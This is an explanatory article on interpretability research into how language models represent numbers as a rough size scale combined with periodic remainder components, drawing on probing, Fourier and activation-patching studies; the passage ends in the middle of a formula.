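# How language models combine approximate size and exact remainders when they represent numbers

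## How a language model turns a number into a vector

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. It represents each piece as a vector, an ordered list of a few thousand numerical values. When a prompt contains 47, some vector inside the network must represent it differently from 46 or 74. Researchers study how this works in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks.

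Researchers have found two kinds of information in these vectors. One part, the size component, changes smoothly as the number grows and tracks roughly how big it is. Other parts, the periodic components, repeat each time the number grows by a fixed amount, such as 2, 5 or 10. They track the exact remainder after dividing by that amount, which for 10 is the last digit.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) used the prompt "15 + 93 =" as their running example in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, following it through a network. This example is enough to show all the mechanisms involved.

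### From text to tokens

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary, and the network receives these instead of characters. Most tokenizers are built with byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair. This turns frequent strings into single tokens and leaves rare ones split into several.

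The largest number that gets a single token is somewhat arbitrary and varies by model. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, has a single token for every number from 0 to 361, as Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) note in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. The range extends to 557 in Pythia-6.9B and 999 in Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT-J, the prompt therefore has four tokens (15, +, 93 and =), and the answer, 108, is a single token. GPT-3's tokenizer lacked tokens for some three-digit strings, so it split four-digit numbers in inconsistent places. According to *Tokenization counts* (2024), the tokenizers for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 instead have a token for every string of one, two or three digits, and they split longer numbers into chunks of three from the left.

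Other developers split every number into digits, so 108 becomes the sequence 1, 0, 8. Alibaba's Qwen models do this, according to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), and *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen* (2026) finds that Qwen3.8 still does. Google's Gemma 4 splits digits too, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI's recent open models and the newer Llamas instead have tokens of up to three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). Outsiders have to infer the scheme for closed models. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports a test of the token-counting service for two Claude models. As the digit string grew longer, the count went up at the first, fourth and seventh digits and so on, which fits groups of three.

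Numbers are easier to study when each is a single token. If 47 is one token, researchers can examine its vector directly and compare the vectors of 0 to 999 to look for patterns. When the tokenizer splits 47 into 4 and 7, no vector represents the whole number until the network has combined the two digits. Most of the early findings therefore concern single-token numbers in GPT-J, GPT-2 and Llama 3, all small models by current standards.

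### Through the layers

Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a vector that the network learned in training and looks up whenever the token appears. The embedding of 15 is the same in a sum, a date or a price. The length of embeddings depends on the model. They have 3,584 values in Qwen2.5-7B and 3,840 in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4.

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers (28 in GPT-J, 48 in GPT-2-XL). Every layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so that something in the vector at 93 can reach the vector at "=". The other part is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which transforms the vector at one position without reference to the others. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on:

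$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is the vector at some position after layer $\ell$. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because it is a sum, it can in principle hold a number's size and its last digit in different directions, and a later layer can use one without the other.

Attention in these models lets each position receive information only from itself and earlier positions. The vector at 15 is therefore the same whatever follows it, and 93 is the first position where the model can combine the two operands. Before the model can answer, the vector at "=" has to contain information about both operands. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that in GPT-J a small set of attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) copies information about the operands to that last position, where MLPs turn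 it into information about the sum.

After the final layer, an output matrix $W^U$ converts the vector at "=" into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If 108 has the highest logit, the model prints 108.

### Rulers and clock hands

A vector can represent a quantity in two quite different ways. One works like a ruler, placing larger numbers further along a single direction, so 17 is close to 16 and 18 and far from 90. A rough reading of the position is enough to give the approximate size, but telling 17 from 18 requires a precise reading.

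The other way is a set of clock hands. Give a hand a period $T$, and let it complete one full turn each time the number grows by $T$. Its position then depends only on the remainder, written $n \bmod T$. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post by an interpretability company, uses 17 as its example: the number is at 1 on the mod-2 circle, at 2 on the mod-5 circle and at 7 on the mod-10 circle. In coordinates, a hand of period $T$ points to

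$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

For the number 17, the period-10 hand has made 1.7 turns and points to 252 degrees, and the period-5 hand has made 3.4 turns and points to 144 degrees. The period-2 hand has only two positions, one for even numbers and one for odd, so its "circle" is a pair of opposite points.

Clock hands have the opposite strengths and weaknesses to the ruler. Going from 17 to 18 moves the period-2 hand to the other side, so the two numbers are easy to tell apart. But 27, 37 and 917 leave all three hands exactly where 17 does. A longer period helps, and Goodfire also describes a mod-100 circle, on which 17 and 27 differ. The two schemes are not sharply separate, though, because the mod-100 hand moves only 3.6 degrees per step. Over a short range it works much like a ruler, and neighbouring numbers are hard to tell apart.

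### Finding the periods

Nobody can see clock hands by looking at a table of 1,000 vectors with 4,000 entries each. The standard way to find them is the discrete Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a sequence repeats at each possible period. The sequence here runs over the numbers themselves, from the vector of 0 to the vector of 999. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, apply it to the embeddings of numbers. Written out with a cosine and a sine, it is

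$$F(T) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T} - i\,\sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right) v_n, \qquad T = \frac{N}{k}$$

where $v_n$ is the embedding of $n$, $N$ is how many numbers there are, $i$ is the imaginary unit and $k$ is a whole number from 1 to $N-1$. The frequency, $k/N$, is the number of turns per step, and the period $T$ is its inverse. A short period is thus a high frequency. With $N = 1000$, the period 10 belongs to $k = 100$ and the period 2 to $k = 500$.

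The expression in brackets is a clock hand, written as a complex number. The formula multiplies each embedding by the hand's position and adds up the results. If one entry of the vector is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, then at period 2 the hand alternates in the same way, so every product is +1 and the sum is 1,000. At period 10 the products are spread evenly around the circle and add up to zero. The power at each frequency is the total of the squared magnitudes of these sums over all entries of the vector, and a peak in power that stands out from its neighbours is called a Fourier spike.

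The transform has no component for a steady rise, so a part of the vector that grows linearly with the number shows up as power at the lowest frequencies, where it is easy to mistake for a component with a long period. Kantamneni and Tegmark are wary of low-frequency components in general. A period also gives a clean peak only if it divides $N$. They therefore ran the analysis on the 360 numbers from 0 to 359, since 360 has many divisors, although they could have used a couple more with GPT-J.

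### Reading the vectors

A more general tool is principal component analysis, or PCA. It finds the direction along which a collection of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the vectors for different numbers along the first two or three directions often shows whether they form a line, a curve or clusters. PCA doesn't use the number each vector represents, so a researcher has to recognise how the pattern relates to the numbers.

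A probe is a small model that learns to predict, from the vectors, a property the researcher has chosen in advance. To test for remainders, Fu and colleagues train a linear classifier to output $n \bmod T$ from the embedding of $n$, then score it on numbers it did not see in training. They correct the score for chance, since random guessing gets half of the mod-2 cases right but only a tenth of the mod-10 cases. If the classifier succeeds, the remainders are linearly separable. This is a stronger property than a Fourier spike. Fu and colleagues prove that a spike can be arbitrarily large even when no linear classifier does noticeably better than chance.

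The logit lens needs no training. It applies the output matrix to the vector at a middle layer $\ell$ instead of the last, computing $W^U h^{(\ell)}$ to show which answer scores highest at that depth. Zhou and colleagues used it on a GPT-2-XL model that they had fine-tuned for addition. Between layers 20 and 30, the top-scoring number was rarely the correct sum but was often within 10 of it.

### Changing the vectors

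All of these methods leave the network alone. Activation patching interferes with it. To test what the vector at 15 contributes, a researcher runs "15 + 93 =" and stores that vector at some layer. The next run uses a different first number, say "40 + 93 =", and the researcher replaces the vector at 40 with the stored one. If the score of 108 rises, the stored vector carried information that the later layers use. Kantamneni and Tegmark measure the effect as

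$$\mathrm{logit}_{\text{patched}}(108) - \mathrm{logit}_{\text{corrupted}}(108)$$

where "corrupted" refers to the second run without the swap, and they average it over 100 pairs of prompts. They also insert an approximation in place of the real vector, built from a formula with a few clock hands in it. If the approximation works nearly as well as the original, the formula has captured most of what matters for the answer.

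Patching can also reveal what kind of information a vector holds. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B for the larger of two numbers and patched activations from the pair (60, 10) into a run on (3, 10). When a patch succeeded, the model answered 3 rather than 60, so the patch had conveyed that the first number was larger but not what it was.

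Swapping a whole vector changes everything in it at once, although the relevant information usually lies in only a few directions among thousands. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns those directions. Earlier methods assumed that each concept has its own neurons, and the paper gives a two-neuron network as a counterexample. The network computes whether two inputs are both true, but its first layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of the two. Swapping one neuron therefore gives wrong results, but the swap works perfectly after the rotation is undone.

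In a language model the method searches for a matrix $R$ whose $k$ columns span a small subspace, and swaps only the coordinates inside it:

$$h = h_o + R\,(R^\top h_c - R^\top h_o)$$

Here $h_o$ is the vector from the original prompt and $h_c$ is the vector from the other prompt. Training adjusts $R$ until the swap produces the intended answer, while the model's own weights stay fixed. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompts "six months after October" and "two months after April". If the subspace holds only the starting month, moving its contents from the first prompt to the second should change the answer from June to December. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer.

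The figure depends on what counts as an answer. Hindupur and colleagues score only the next token, which for Qwen is a single digit. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026), which swaps 22 of Gemma 4's 3,840 dimensions, uses a harder test that requires the whole number to be correct.

A successful patch is better evidence that a model uses information than a successful probe is. A probe shows that the information is present in a vector, but it does so with parameters that are not part of the model, and later layers may not use that information. For example, Hindupur and colleagues found that PCA shows the numbers in Qwen2.5 along a curve, but the model makes little use of the curvature. Swapping the position along one straight direction is enough to change the outcome of a comparison. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli,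 2026) also cites earlier results in which size information was visible at every layer but had a causal role only in the early ones.

Patching has weaknesses too. A learned subspace is also a product of training, so its score needs a baseline. Juan and colleagues use random subspaces of the same size. Edits can also be unnaturally strong. When Feucht and colleagues set the clock hands in Llama 3.1 to a new sum, they had to enlarge the hands tenfold to steer the answer, which suggests that later layers also rely on other information.

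Researchers do not fully agree on what these tools have found. Goodfire rejects the straight line in its post and describes numbers as circles alone, while Kantamneni and Tegmark fit one straight line plus several circles, a shape they call a generalised helix. If a model represents numbers with both a line and circles, how do they fit into one vector, why would a network need both, and which does it use when it adds, compares or estimates?

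## The component that tracks approximate size

*Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (2019) reports how well a linear regression could recover an integer from its embedding in the language models of the time. For BERT, a Google model from 2018, the typical error was 3.2 on numbers from 0 to 50 and 64 on numbers from 0 to 999, about 6% of the range in both cases. *Exploring Internal Numeracy in Language Models* (2024) applied PCA to ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. The numbers from 0 to 20 fell mostly in order along a line, but those above ten bunched together. Newer models show the same limited precision and uneven spacing. Researchers disagree mainly about the spacing.

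### A nearly straight line in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark examined the output vectors of GPT-J's first layer, because earlier work had found that this layer matters for numerical tasks. For the numbers 0 to 99, a plot of the first principal component against the number is close to a straight line. If the component tracked the number's logarithm, the plot would bend sharply, with 10 about halfway between 1 and 99. When they extended the range to 360, the component jumped at 100. They inferred that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers in a different space, which they saw as a reason to study only sums of numbers below 100.

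They also measured how the distance between two numbers' vectors changed as the gap between the numbers grew. Among the numbers 0 to 9, the distance grew roughly in proportion to the gap. Among 0 to 99, it kept growing, but more and more slowly. If the vectors held only clock hands with periods 2, 5 and 10, the distance would fall back to zero whenever the gap was a multiple of ten, so the continued growth shows that the vectors also hold something else.

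The slowdown is harder to interpret. It could mean that the size component is compressed. But the distance between whole vectors also includes the circular components that track remainders. Two points on a circle can never be further apart than its diameter, so that part of the distance levels off even if the size component spaces numbers evenly.

### How precisely a linear probe can read it

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, tested a much wider range. They wrote 9,000 addition problems of the form "What is the sum of 5678 and 1234?", with 1,000 problems for each length from 2 to 10 digits, and ran them through two Llama 2 models and Mistral-7B. Llama 2 splits numbers into digits, so they took the vector at a number's last digit, where the model has seen all of it. For every layer they then fitted a linear probe, choosing the weights $w$ and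 constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum \left(\log_2 x - w^\top h - b\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $x$ is the number, $h$ is its vector and the last term keeps the weights small. The target is the logarithm of the number. Zhu and colleagues chose it for numerical stability, since the raw values run from 10 to nearly 10 billion.

The predictions correlated strongly with the true values at every layer, but the number of digits alone is enough to produce a strong correlation. Measured in powers of ten, the variance between the nine lengths is 6.67, while the variance within a length is only about 0.07 if the numbers are spread evenly. A probe that could read only the number of digits would therefore reach an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of about 0.99. A control experiment shows that the vectors hold more than the number of digits. Zhu and colleagues trained probes to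 predict a random number that had the same length as the operands but did not appear in the prompt, and those probes did worse than the probes for the real operands.

The predictions were not accurate enough to recover exact values. Zhu and colleagues counted a prediction as approximately right if it was within 1% of the true number, which for 5 billion allows an error of 50 million. Fewer than half of the predictions met this standard at any layer.

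Precision also varied with depth. In Llama 2's first layer, the probe's predictions were similar for all numbers of the same length, as if they depended on little besides the length. By layer 10 they were close to the true values, but in late layers they became noisy again. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model starts with a rough estimate from the token count and then refines it.

They also tried a small neural network with 256 hidden units, to see whether a more flexible probe would recover the exact numbers. It did no better, which they took as evidence that the encoding is linear or close to it. But the failure depended on the kind of probe. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) compared four probes on the embeddings of 0 to 999 in the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families. One probe predicted the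 number, one predicted its logarithm, one used binary digits and one used sine and cosine waves. The wave-based probe identified the exact integer almost every time in most models and consistently beat the others, although it did poorly on OLMo 2 32B.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) extended this to the internal layers and to numbers in ordinary sentences. Its wave-based probes were usually more than 90% accurate, and again more accurate than the linear ones. The vector therefore holds the exact number, at least for single-token numbers, and the imprecision is in the part that a linear size probe reads.

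Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the direction that their probes found. While Mistral-7B was adding four-digit numbers, they pushed the vector at the last position in layers 14 to 19 along the probe's direction for the answer. The model gave a larger answer in 73% of cases, far more often than in their baseline. This is causal evidence, but the test is lenient because any larger number counts as a success. The intervention gave little control over how much the answer increased. In one example, the answer to 2936 + 3519 went from 6455 to 12515.

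A second experiment suggests that the model does not use all the size information that a probe can find. When Mistral processes 5678 digit by digit, a probe at the 7 can read the running value, which is the number formed by the digits so far, 567. Zhu and colleagues replaced the vector at that position with the one from 9999, where the running value is 999. The model's answer to 5678 + 1234 changed from 6912 to 6932, as it would if the 7 were a 9. If the model used the running value to add, the answer should have changed far more.

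### Linear or logarithmic

In the title of Zhu and colleagues' paper, "linearly" means that a weighted sum of the vector's entries gives the answer, here $\log_2 x$. The result therefore doesn't show whether the numbers are evenly spaced, and if anything it fits a logarithmic scale.

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) measured the spacing directly in *Number Representations in LLMs*. They used numbers from 1 to 20 and from clusters around higher powers of ten, such as 81 to 120. The researchers prompted the model with a few examples of copying a number and recorded the vector at the final equals sign. They then projected the vectors onto one dimension with PCA and measured how the gaps between neighbouring clusters changed. Their scaling index, $\beta$, is the ratio of each gap to the previous one. If the spacing is linear, the gap from 100 to 1,000 is ten times the gap from 10 to 100,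 so $\beta$ is 10. If it is logarithmic, the gaps are equal and $\beta$ is 1. A value below 1 means even stronger compression.

They repeated the analysis with partial least squares (PLS), which resembles PCA but finds directions that vary together with a target the researcher supplies, in this case the raw number.

| Model | Order preserved (PCA) | $\beta$ with PCA | $\beta$ with PLS |
|---|---|---|---|
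| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.93 |

The second column is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the projection keeps all the numbers in order. Llama 3.1's projection does not, so its $\beta$ from PCA means little. For the other models, PCA gives $\beta$ values between 0.54 and 1.33. A linear scale would give 10 by AlQuabeh and colleagues' definition, so these models are all much closer to logarithmic spacing, although the paper describes the higher values as approaching linear.

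PLS gives higher values for every model, and much higher ones for Mistral. The two methods picked different layers (3 and 7), but AlQuabeh and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the target. A vector with thousands of entries has many possible directions, and training a probe on raw values will find a combination that spreads the large numbers out. A successful probe shows that some direction matches its target, but other directions may match a different target. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), however, the difference between two lengths was easier to decode from Qwen3-4B on a log scale than on a linear one, which favours logarithms.

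AlQuabeh and colleagues also ran random letter strings of matching lengths through the models, to check that they were measuring numerical size and not string length. Numbers fitted a single line better than letters did in every model. But in Pythia the letter strings were well ordered too (0.89), and their $\beta$ of 0.53 was almost the same as the one for numbers. Mistral's letter strings were equally well ordered, with a $\beta$ of 0.60. In those two models, at least, string length is enough to produce an ordered and compressed line.

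Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, tried to settle the matter with methods from psychophysics, the study of how perception relates to physical quantities. Weber's law says that the smallest difference people notice between two quantities is a fixed proportion of their size, which is what a logarithmic internal scale would produce. Cacioli put 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 into five sentences, averaged each number's vectors, and calculated the distance between the vectors for all 325 pairs. He then compared two formulas for that distance:

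$$d = a + b\,|n_1 - n_2| \qquad\text{and}\qquad d = a + b\,|\log n_1 - \log n_2|$$

In the best layers of Llama 3 8B, the logarithmic formula explained 83–88% of the variance in distances, and the linear one explained 14–32%. The logarithmic formula also fit better in every layer that counted towards the main test, in both Llama and Mistral. The ranking was the same in Qwen2.5, but the fit was weaker. When Cacioli separated the effect of size from that of digit count, log-magnitude accounted for 55–63% of the variance and digit count for 8–15%.

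Cacioli concludes that AlQuabeh and Zhu are both right, because linear probes can succeed on a logarithmic curve, which is nearly straight over short stretches. But the two results conflict less than he suggests. He writes that Zhu and colleagues found linear targets to work better than logarithmic ones, but their main probes had only a logarithmic target.

The choice of range matters so much because a short stretch of a logarithmic curve is nearly straight. Such a curve strays from a straight line by at most 9% of its total rise between 50 and 100, but by up to 58% between 1 and 1,000. A study of a narrow range may therefore be unable to tell the two scales apart. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) covered only 1 to 9, and the similarities between vectors fitted the difference between two numbers and their ratio almost equally well. A short range does not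 explain why GPT-J's first principal component is close to a line from 1 to 99, because a logarithmic curve is far from straight over that range.

Cacioli's percentages also depend on which numbers he chose. He spaced them roughly logarithmically, and of the 17 values from 10 upwards, 16 end in zero. Periodic components with periods 2, 5 and 10 are the same for all 16, so they add nothing to the distances between them. With consecutive numbers such as 40, 41 and 42, those components would change at every step, and log-magnitude would presumably explain less. Cacioli planned to search for periodic structure only if the smooth formulas fitted badly, and he didn't run the search because they fitted well.

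He also says that any smooth compression would give similar results, and that he did not test a scale made of several straight pieces. That scale deserves more attention because of what happens when numbers gain a digit.

### Breaks where numbers gain a digit

In his study of categorical perception, Cacioli compared the vectors of the numbers 4 to 20 in six models with between 4 and 9 billion parameters. The logarithmic formula fit better when he added a fixed extra distance for pairs on opposite sides of 10, in every layer of the main analysis and in all six models. Crossing the boundary explained between 5% (Llama 3) and 27% (Phi-3.5-mini) of the variance beyond what log-distance explained. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average step nearby, while steps around 15 were of ordinary length.

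The break at 100 was much bigger than the one at 10. For numbers from 70 to 130, the extra distance improved the fit 3.9 to 12.7 times as much as it had at 10. A fake boundary at 150 made little difference to the fit.

Most of these models use more tokens for 10 than for 9, but this difference isn't needed to produce the breaks. Llama 3 has one token for each number in the experiment, and its vectors show both breaks. Cacioli concludes that the change in written form is enough. That explanation is incomplete, because Llama 3 receives 100 as a single token rather than as three characters. It must have learned from the way people use these numbers that 99 and 100 belong to different groups. Familiar categories don't always have this effect, since the same analysis found no extra distance between temperatures that people call cold and those they call hot.

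Because of these breaks, a number line with a separate section for each number of digits, and a jump between sections, describes the size component better than a single continuous line. In five of the six models, adding a fixed distance at 10 fitted better than stretching the existing distances proportionally, as expected if there is a jump.

A scale divided into sections by digit count could also explain much of the dispute over whether the representation is linear or logarithmic. The number of digits is a crude logarithm, since it goes up by one each time a number grows tenfold. If a model spaced numbers evenly within each section and made the sections about equally long, the scale would look logarithmic from 1 to 1,000 and straight from 10 to 99. That would fit GPT-J's line and its jump at 100, as well as the bands in Llama 2's first layer. Digit count alone is not enough, because log-magnitude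 explained far more of the variance than digit count did in Cacioli's Weber's law study. But none of these experiments settles whether the spacing within a section is even or logarithmic, because the difference is too small.

### What the size component can distinguish

On a logarithmic scale, consecutive whole numbers get closer together as they get larger. In units of $\log_2$, the step from 3 to 4 is 0.42, from 47 to 48 is 0.03, and from 947 to 948 is 0.0015. A reading with an error of up to 1% can identify any whole number below 50, but around 930 it leaves 19 candidates.

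Actual readings are often worse. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports probes for $\log_2$ in Mistral-7B with an $R^2$ above 0.998 on synthetic data, but the median error was 19% on numbers in scientific papers. At that error, about half of the readings for 93 would fall between 75 and 111. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's vectors with an $R^2$ of 0.997, but the fit was still too imprecise for reliable addition.

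Size may also account for only a small part of the vector even when $R^2$ is high. In *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*, Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026) could reconstruct numbers from embeddings with an $R^2$ of at least 0.95, yet the principal components explained less than 40% of the variance. They call the rest noise, but periodic components would also count as noise in an analysis designed to find only a smooth scale.

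The size component is enough to tell 15 from 93, and usually to tell how many digits a number has. It is almost useless for finding remainders, since odd and even numbers alternate. In Qwen2.5-Math, Hu and colleagues found that the direction separating odd from even numbers is at 88.8 degrees to the direction of increasing size, so moving along one barely changes the position along the other. For "15 + 93 =", a rough estimate of size can place the answer near 110 and rule out 18 or 1,080, but it can barely distinguish 107, 108 and 109.

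## The components that track exact remainders

To pick 108 over 107 and 109, a model needs information that changes sharply from one number to the next. The periodic components supply this information. They first appeared as peaks in the spectra of number embeddings.

### Spikes in the number embeddings

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues applied the Fourier transform to the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 520 in their fine-tuned GPT-2-XL. Periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out. The embeddings of other pre-trained models had similar spectra. When they sorted GPT-2's number embeddings into ten clusters, the numbers grouped by size and by whether they were multiples of ten.

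Fu and colleagues published a much wider survey in April 2026 and found spikes at 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined. The transformers ranged from GPT-2 to Llama 4 and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. The same spikes appeared in Mamba and Falcon-Mamba, language models that carry a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention. They also appeared in GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014 built from counts of which words occur near each other. Counts of how often each number occurs in text have these spikes too, so a spike alone doesn't show that a model can use the remainder.

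The periods 2, 5 and 10 seem natural in base ten. The period 2.5 in GPT-2-XL also fits, because the last digit can be written as a sum of waves, one of which has period 2.5. It is less obvious because remainders modulo 2.5 are rarely useful for whole numbers.

### How digits become waves

Take any quantity $f(n)$ that depends only on the last digit of $n$. It could be one entry of an embedding that stored nothing else. Ten values describe it completely, one for each digit, and it repeats every ten numbers. Only waves that complete a whole number of turns in ten steps can contribute to it:

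$$f(n) = a_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{4}\left(a_k\cos\frac{2\pi k n}{10} + b_k\sin\frac{2\pi k n}{10}\right) + a_5\cos \pi n$$

The waves have periods of $10/k$, or 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2. Faster waves add nothing, because at whole numbers a wave with $k = 6$ has the same values as a wave with $k = 4$ running in the opposite direction. The period-2 wave needs no sine, since $\sin \pi n$ is zero at every whole number. That leaves ten coefficients for ten values, so every $f$ has exactly one set of coefficients.

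As an example, let $f$ be 1 when the last digit is 8 and 0 otherwise. With $m = n - 8$, the formula becomes

$$f(n) = \frac{1}{10}\left(1 + 2\cos\frac{2\pi m}{10} + 2\cos\frac{4\pi m}{10} + 2\cos\frac{6\pi m}{10} + 2\cos\frac{8\pi m}{10} + \cos \pi m\right)$$

Together, the five smooth waves distinguish 108 from both of its neighbours. For 108, $m$ is 100 and every cosine equals 1, so the total is 1. For 107 or 109, the middle four cosines are 0.81, 0.31, −0.31 and −0.81, which add up to 0. The last cosine is −1 and cancels the constant, so the total is 0.

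The waves can also be grouped by the remainders they track. The period-2 wave separates odd numbers from even ones. The waves of period 5 and 2.5 together separate the five remainders modulo 5, which is why GPT-2-XL has a spike at 2.5. The waves of period 10 and 10/3 change sign when a number grows by 5, so they depend on both the remainder modulo 2 and the remainder modulo 5. Together, these two remainders determine a number's last digit. For example, 108 is even and leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, so its last digit must be 8.

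If an embedding had a separate, equally strong direction for each last digit, all five spikes, including the one at period 10/3, would be equally tall. Zhou and colleagues do not list 10/3 among the periods that stand out in GPT-2-XL. This suggests that the model represents some pairs of digits as closer together than others, rather than representing all ten as unrelated labels.

The tens digit repeats every 100 numbers, so it needs waves with a period of 100 and fractions of 100, such as 50, 33.3 and 25. It doesn't use the five periods that the last digit uses, because each of those waves adds up to zero across any run of numbers with the same tens digit, such as 40 to 49. The two digits therefore use separate sets of waves, and a model can store both in one vector without confusing them.

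A dial that shows the tens digit is almost the same as a clock hand of period 100. The dial points to 4, at 144 degrees, for every number from 40 to 49, while the hand moves smoothly and reaches 169 degrees at 47. But about 97% of the power in the dial's movement is at period 100, and the remaining 3% comes from the faster waves that turn a smooth rotation into steps. The power at period 100 is hard to pick out in a spectrum because the size component also contributes power at such low frequencies.

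A digit code and a Fourier code can thus represent the same information in different coordinates. A fixed, invertible matrix converts the ten indicators for the last digit into the ten wave coefficients. A linear probe's weights can include this matrix or its inverse, so a probe can recover either code from the same vectors. If one research group reports digits in a model's vectors and another reports waves, the findings need not conflict.

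### Reading digits from circles

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) first looked at the mistakes models make in addition. They had Llama 3 8B solve 5,000 addition problems, each with seven numbers and a sum below 1,000. Most of the wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. When the model added four to eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit, and often it was not the last. For a sum of 833, the model was more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. GPT-4o showed the same pattern, though it took problems with 15 numbers to produce enough mistakes to study.

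Zhou and colleagues had already noticed this in simpler sums, where multiples of 10 made up 93% of the errors in GPT-J, 87% in Google's PaLM 2 and 100% in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These errors leave the last digit right, whereas a model that relied only on a noisy estimate of size would mostly miss by small amounts. They do not show how the model represents digits internally, though, since a person who adds in columns and forgets a carry is also off by 10 or 100.

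In another test, Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in a single digit, such as 121 and 171. The model was right 94% of the time when the ones digit differed, 97% when the tens digit differed and 92% when the hundreds digit differed. If it had compared the numbers by overall size, it should have done best on the pairs that differed in the hundreds digit, because those numbers are furthest apart.

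They then looked for the digits inside the network. For each digit $d$ of a number, they trained a probe with a matrix $P$ that maps the number's vector $h$ onto a circle with ten positions:

$$P h \approx \left(\cos\frac{2\pi d}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi d}{10}\right)$$

Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B were given the numbers up to 2,000, one at a time, and the vector $h$ at the last token was recorded in every layer. The probes were trained on 1,800 of the numbers and tested on the other 200. Each probe $P$ maps $h$ to $Ph$, and dividing the angle of $Ph$ by 36 degrees gives the digit.

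From layer 3 onwards, the probes correctly identified every digit of a number 91% of the time on average in Llama 3 and 92% in Mistral. They made no mistakes in Mistral's best layer. Mistral receives numbers as single digits, but Llama 3 receives a number such as 375 as one token, so it must have learned which digits the token contains.

Levy and Geva repeated the test with the same numbers written in other bases. Accuracy in base 5 was 67% for Llama 3 and 72% for Mistral, but it was 16% or less in all the other bases from 2 to 14. Base 5 may do better because its last three digits repeat every 5, 25 and 125 numbers. These periods all divide 1,000, so a number's last three decimal digits determine its last three base-5 digits.

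A probe for the whole value, with 2,000 positions on a single circle, was right less than 1% of the time. Neighbouring positions on such a circle are 0.18 degrees apart, so the result shows that no single circle is precise enough to identify the whole value. Levy and Geva go too far when they take this as evidence that models represent digits rather than values, because it does not rule out a size component alongside the digits. They acknowledge that the vectors may hold other representations.

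Their probes also cannot show whether the model stores digits or waves, because the two look almost the same to the probes. The circle they test for in the last digit is identical to a clock hand of period 10. The circle for the tens digit is the dial from the previous section, which is nearly a clock hand of period 100.

To find out whether the model uses these circles, Levy and Geva ran prompts such as "375 + 0 =" through Llama 3 and flipped one digit's circle in layer 3, which should add 5 to that digit modulo 10. Flipping the tens digit of 375, for example, should make the model answer 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer in 10% of cases for the tens digit and 15% for the other two, and came close in about half. A similar edit along a linear size direction produced the exact target less than 1% of the time. These results show that the circles affect the answer, but most edits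 failed to produce the exact target. Levy and Geva suggest that the model has other copies of the information, or that some of it had already moved elsewhere before layer 3.

### Reading the whole number from waves

The wave-based probe of Kadlčík and colleagues, which could identify almost every integer from 0 to 999 from its embedding, works without separate digits. An ordinary classifier can't do this task. Each number has only one embedding, so a classifier has nothing to learn from for the numbers it will be tested on. The wave-based probe avoids this by giving each number a known position in advance. It scores every candidate $n$ as

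$$\mathrm{score}(n) = (W_{\text{out}}\, s_n)^\top (W_{\text{in}}\, v)$$

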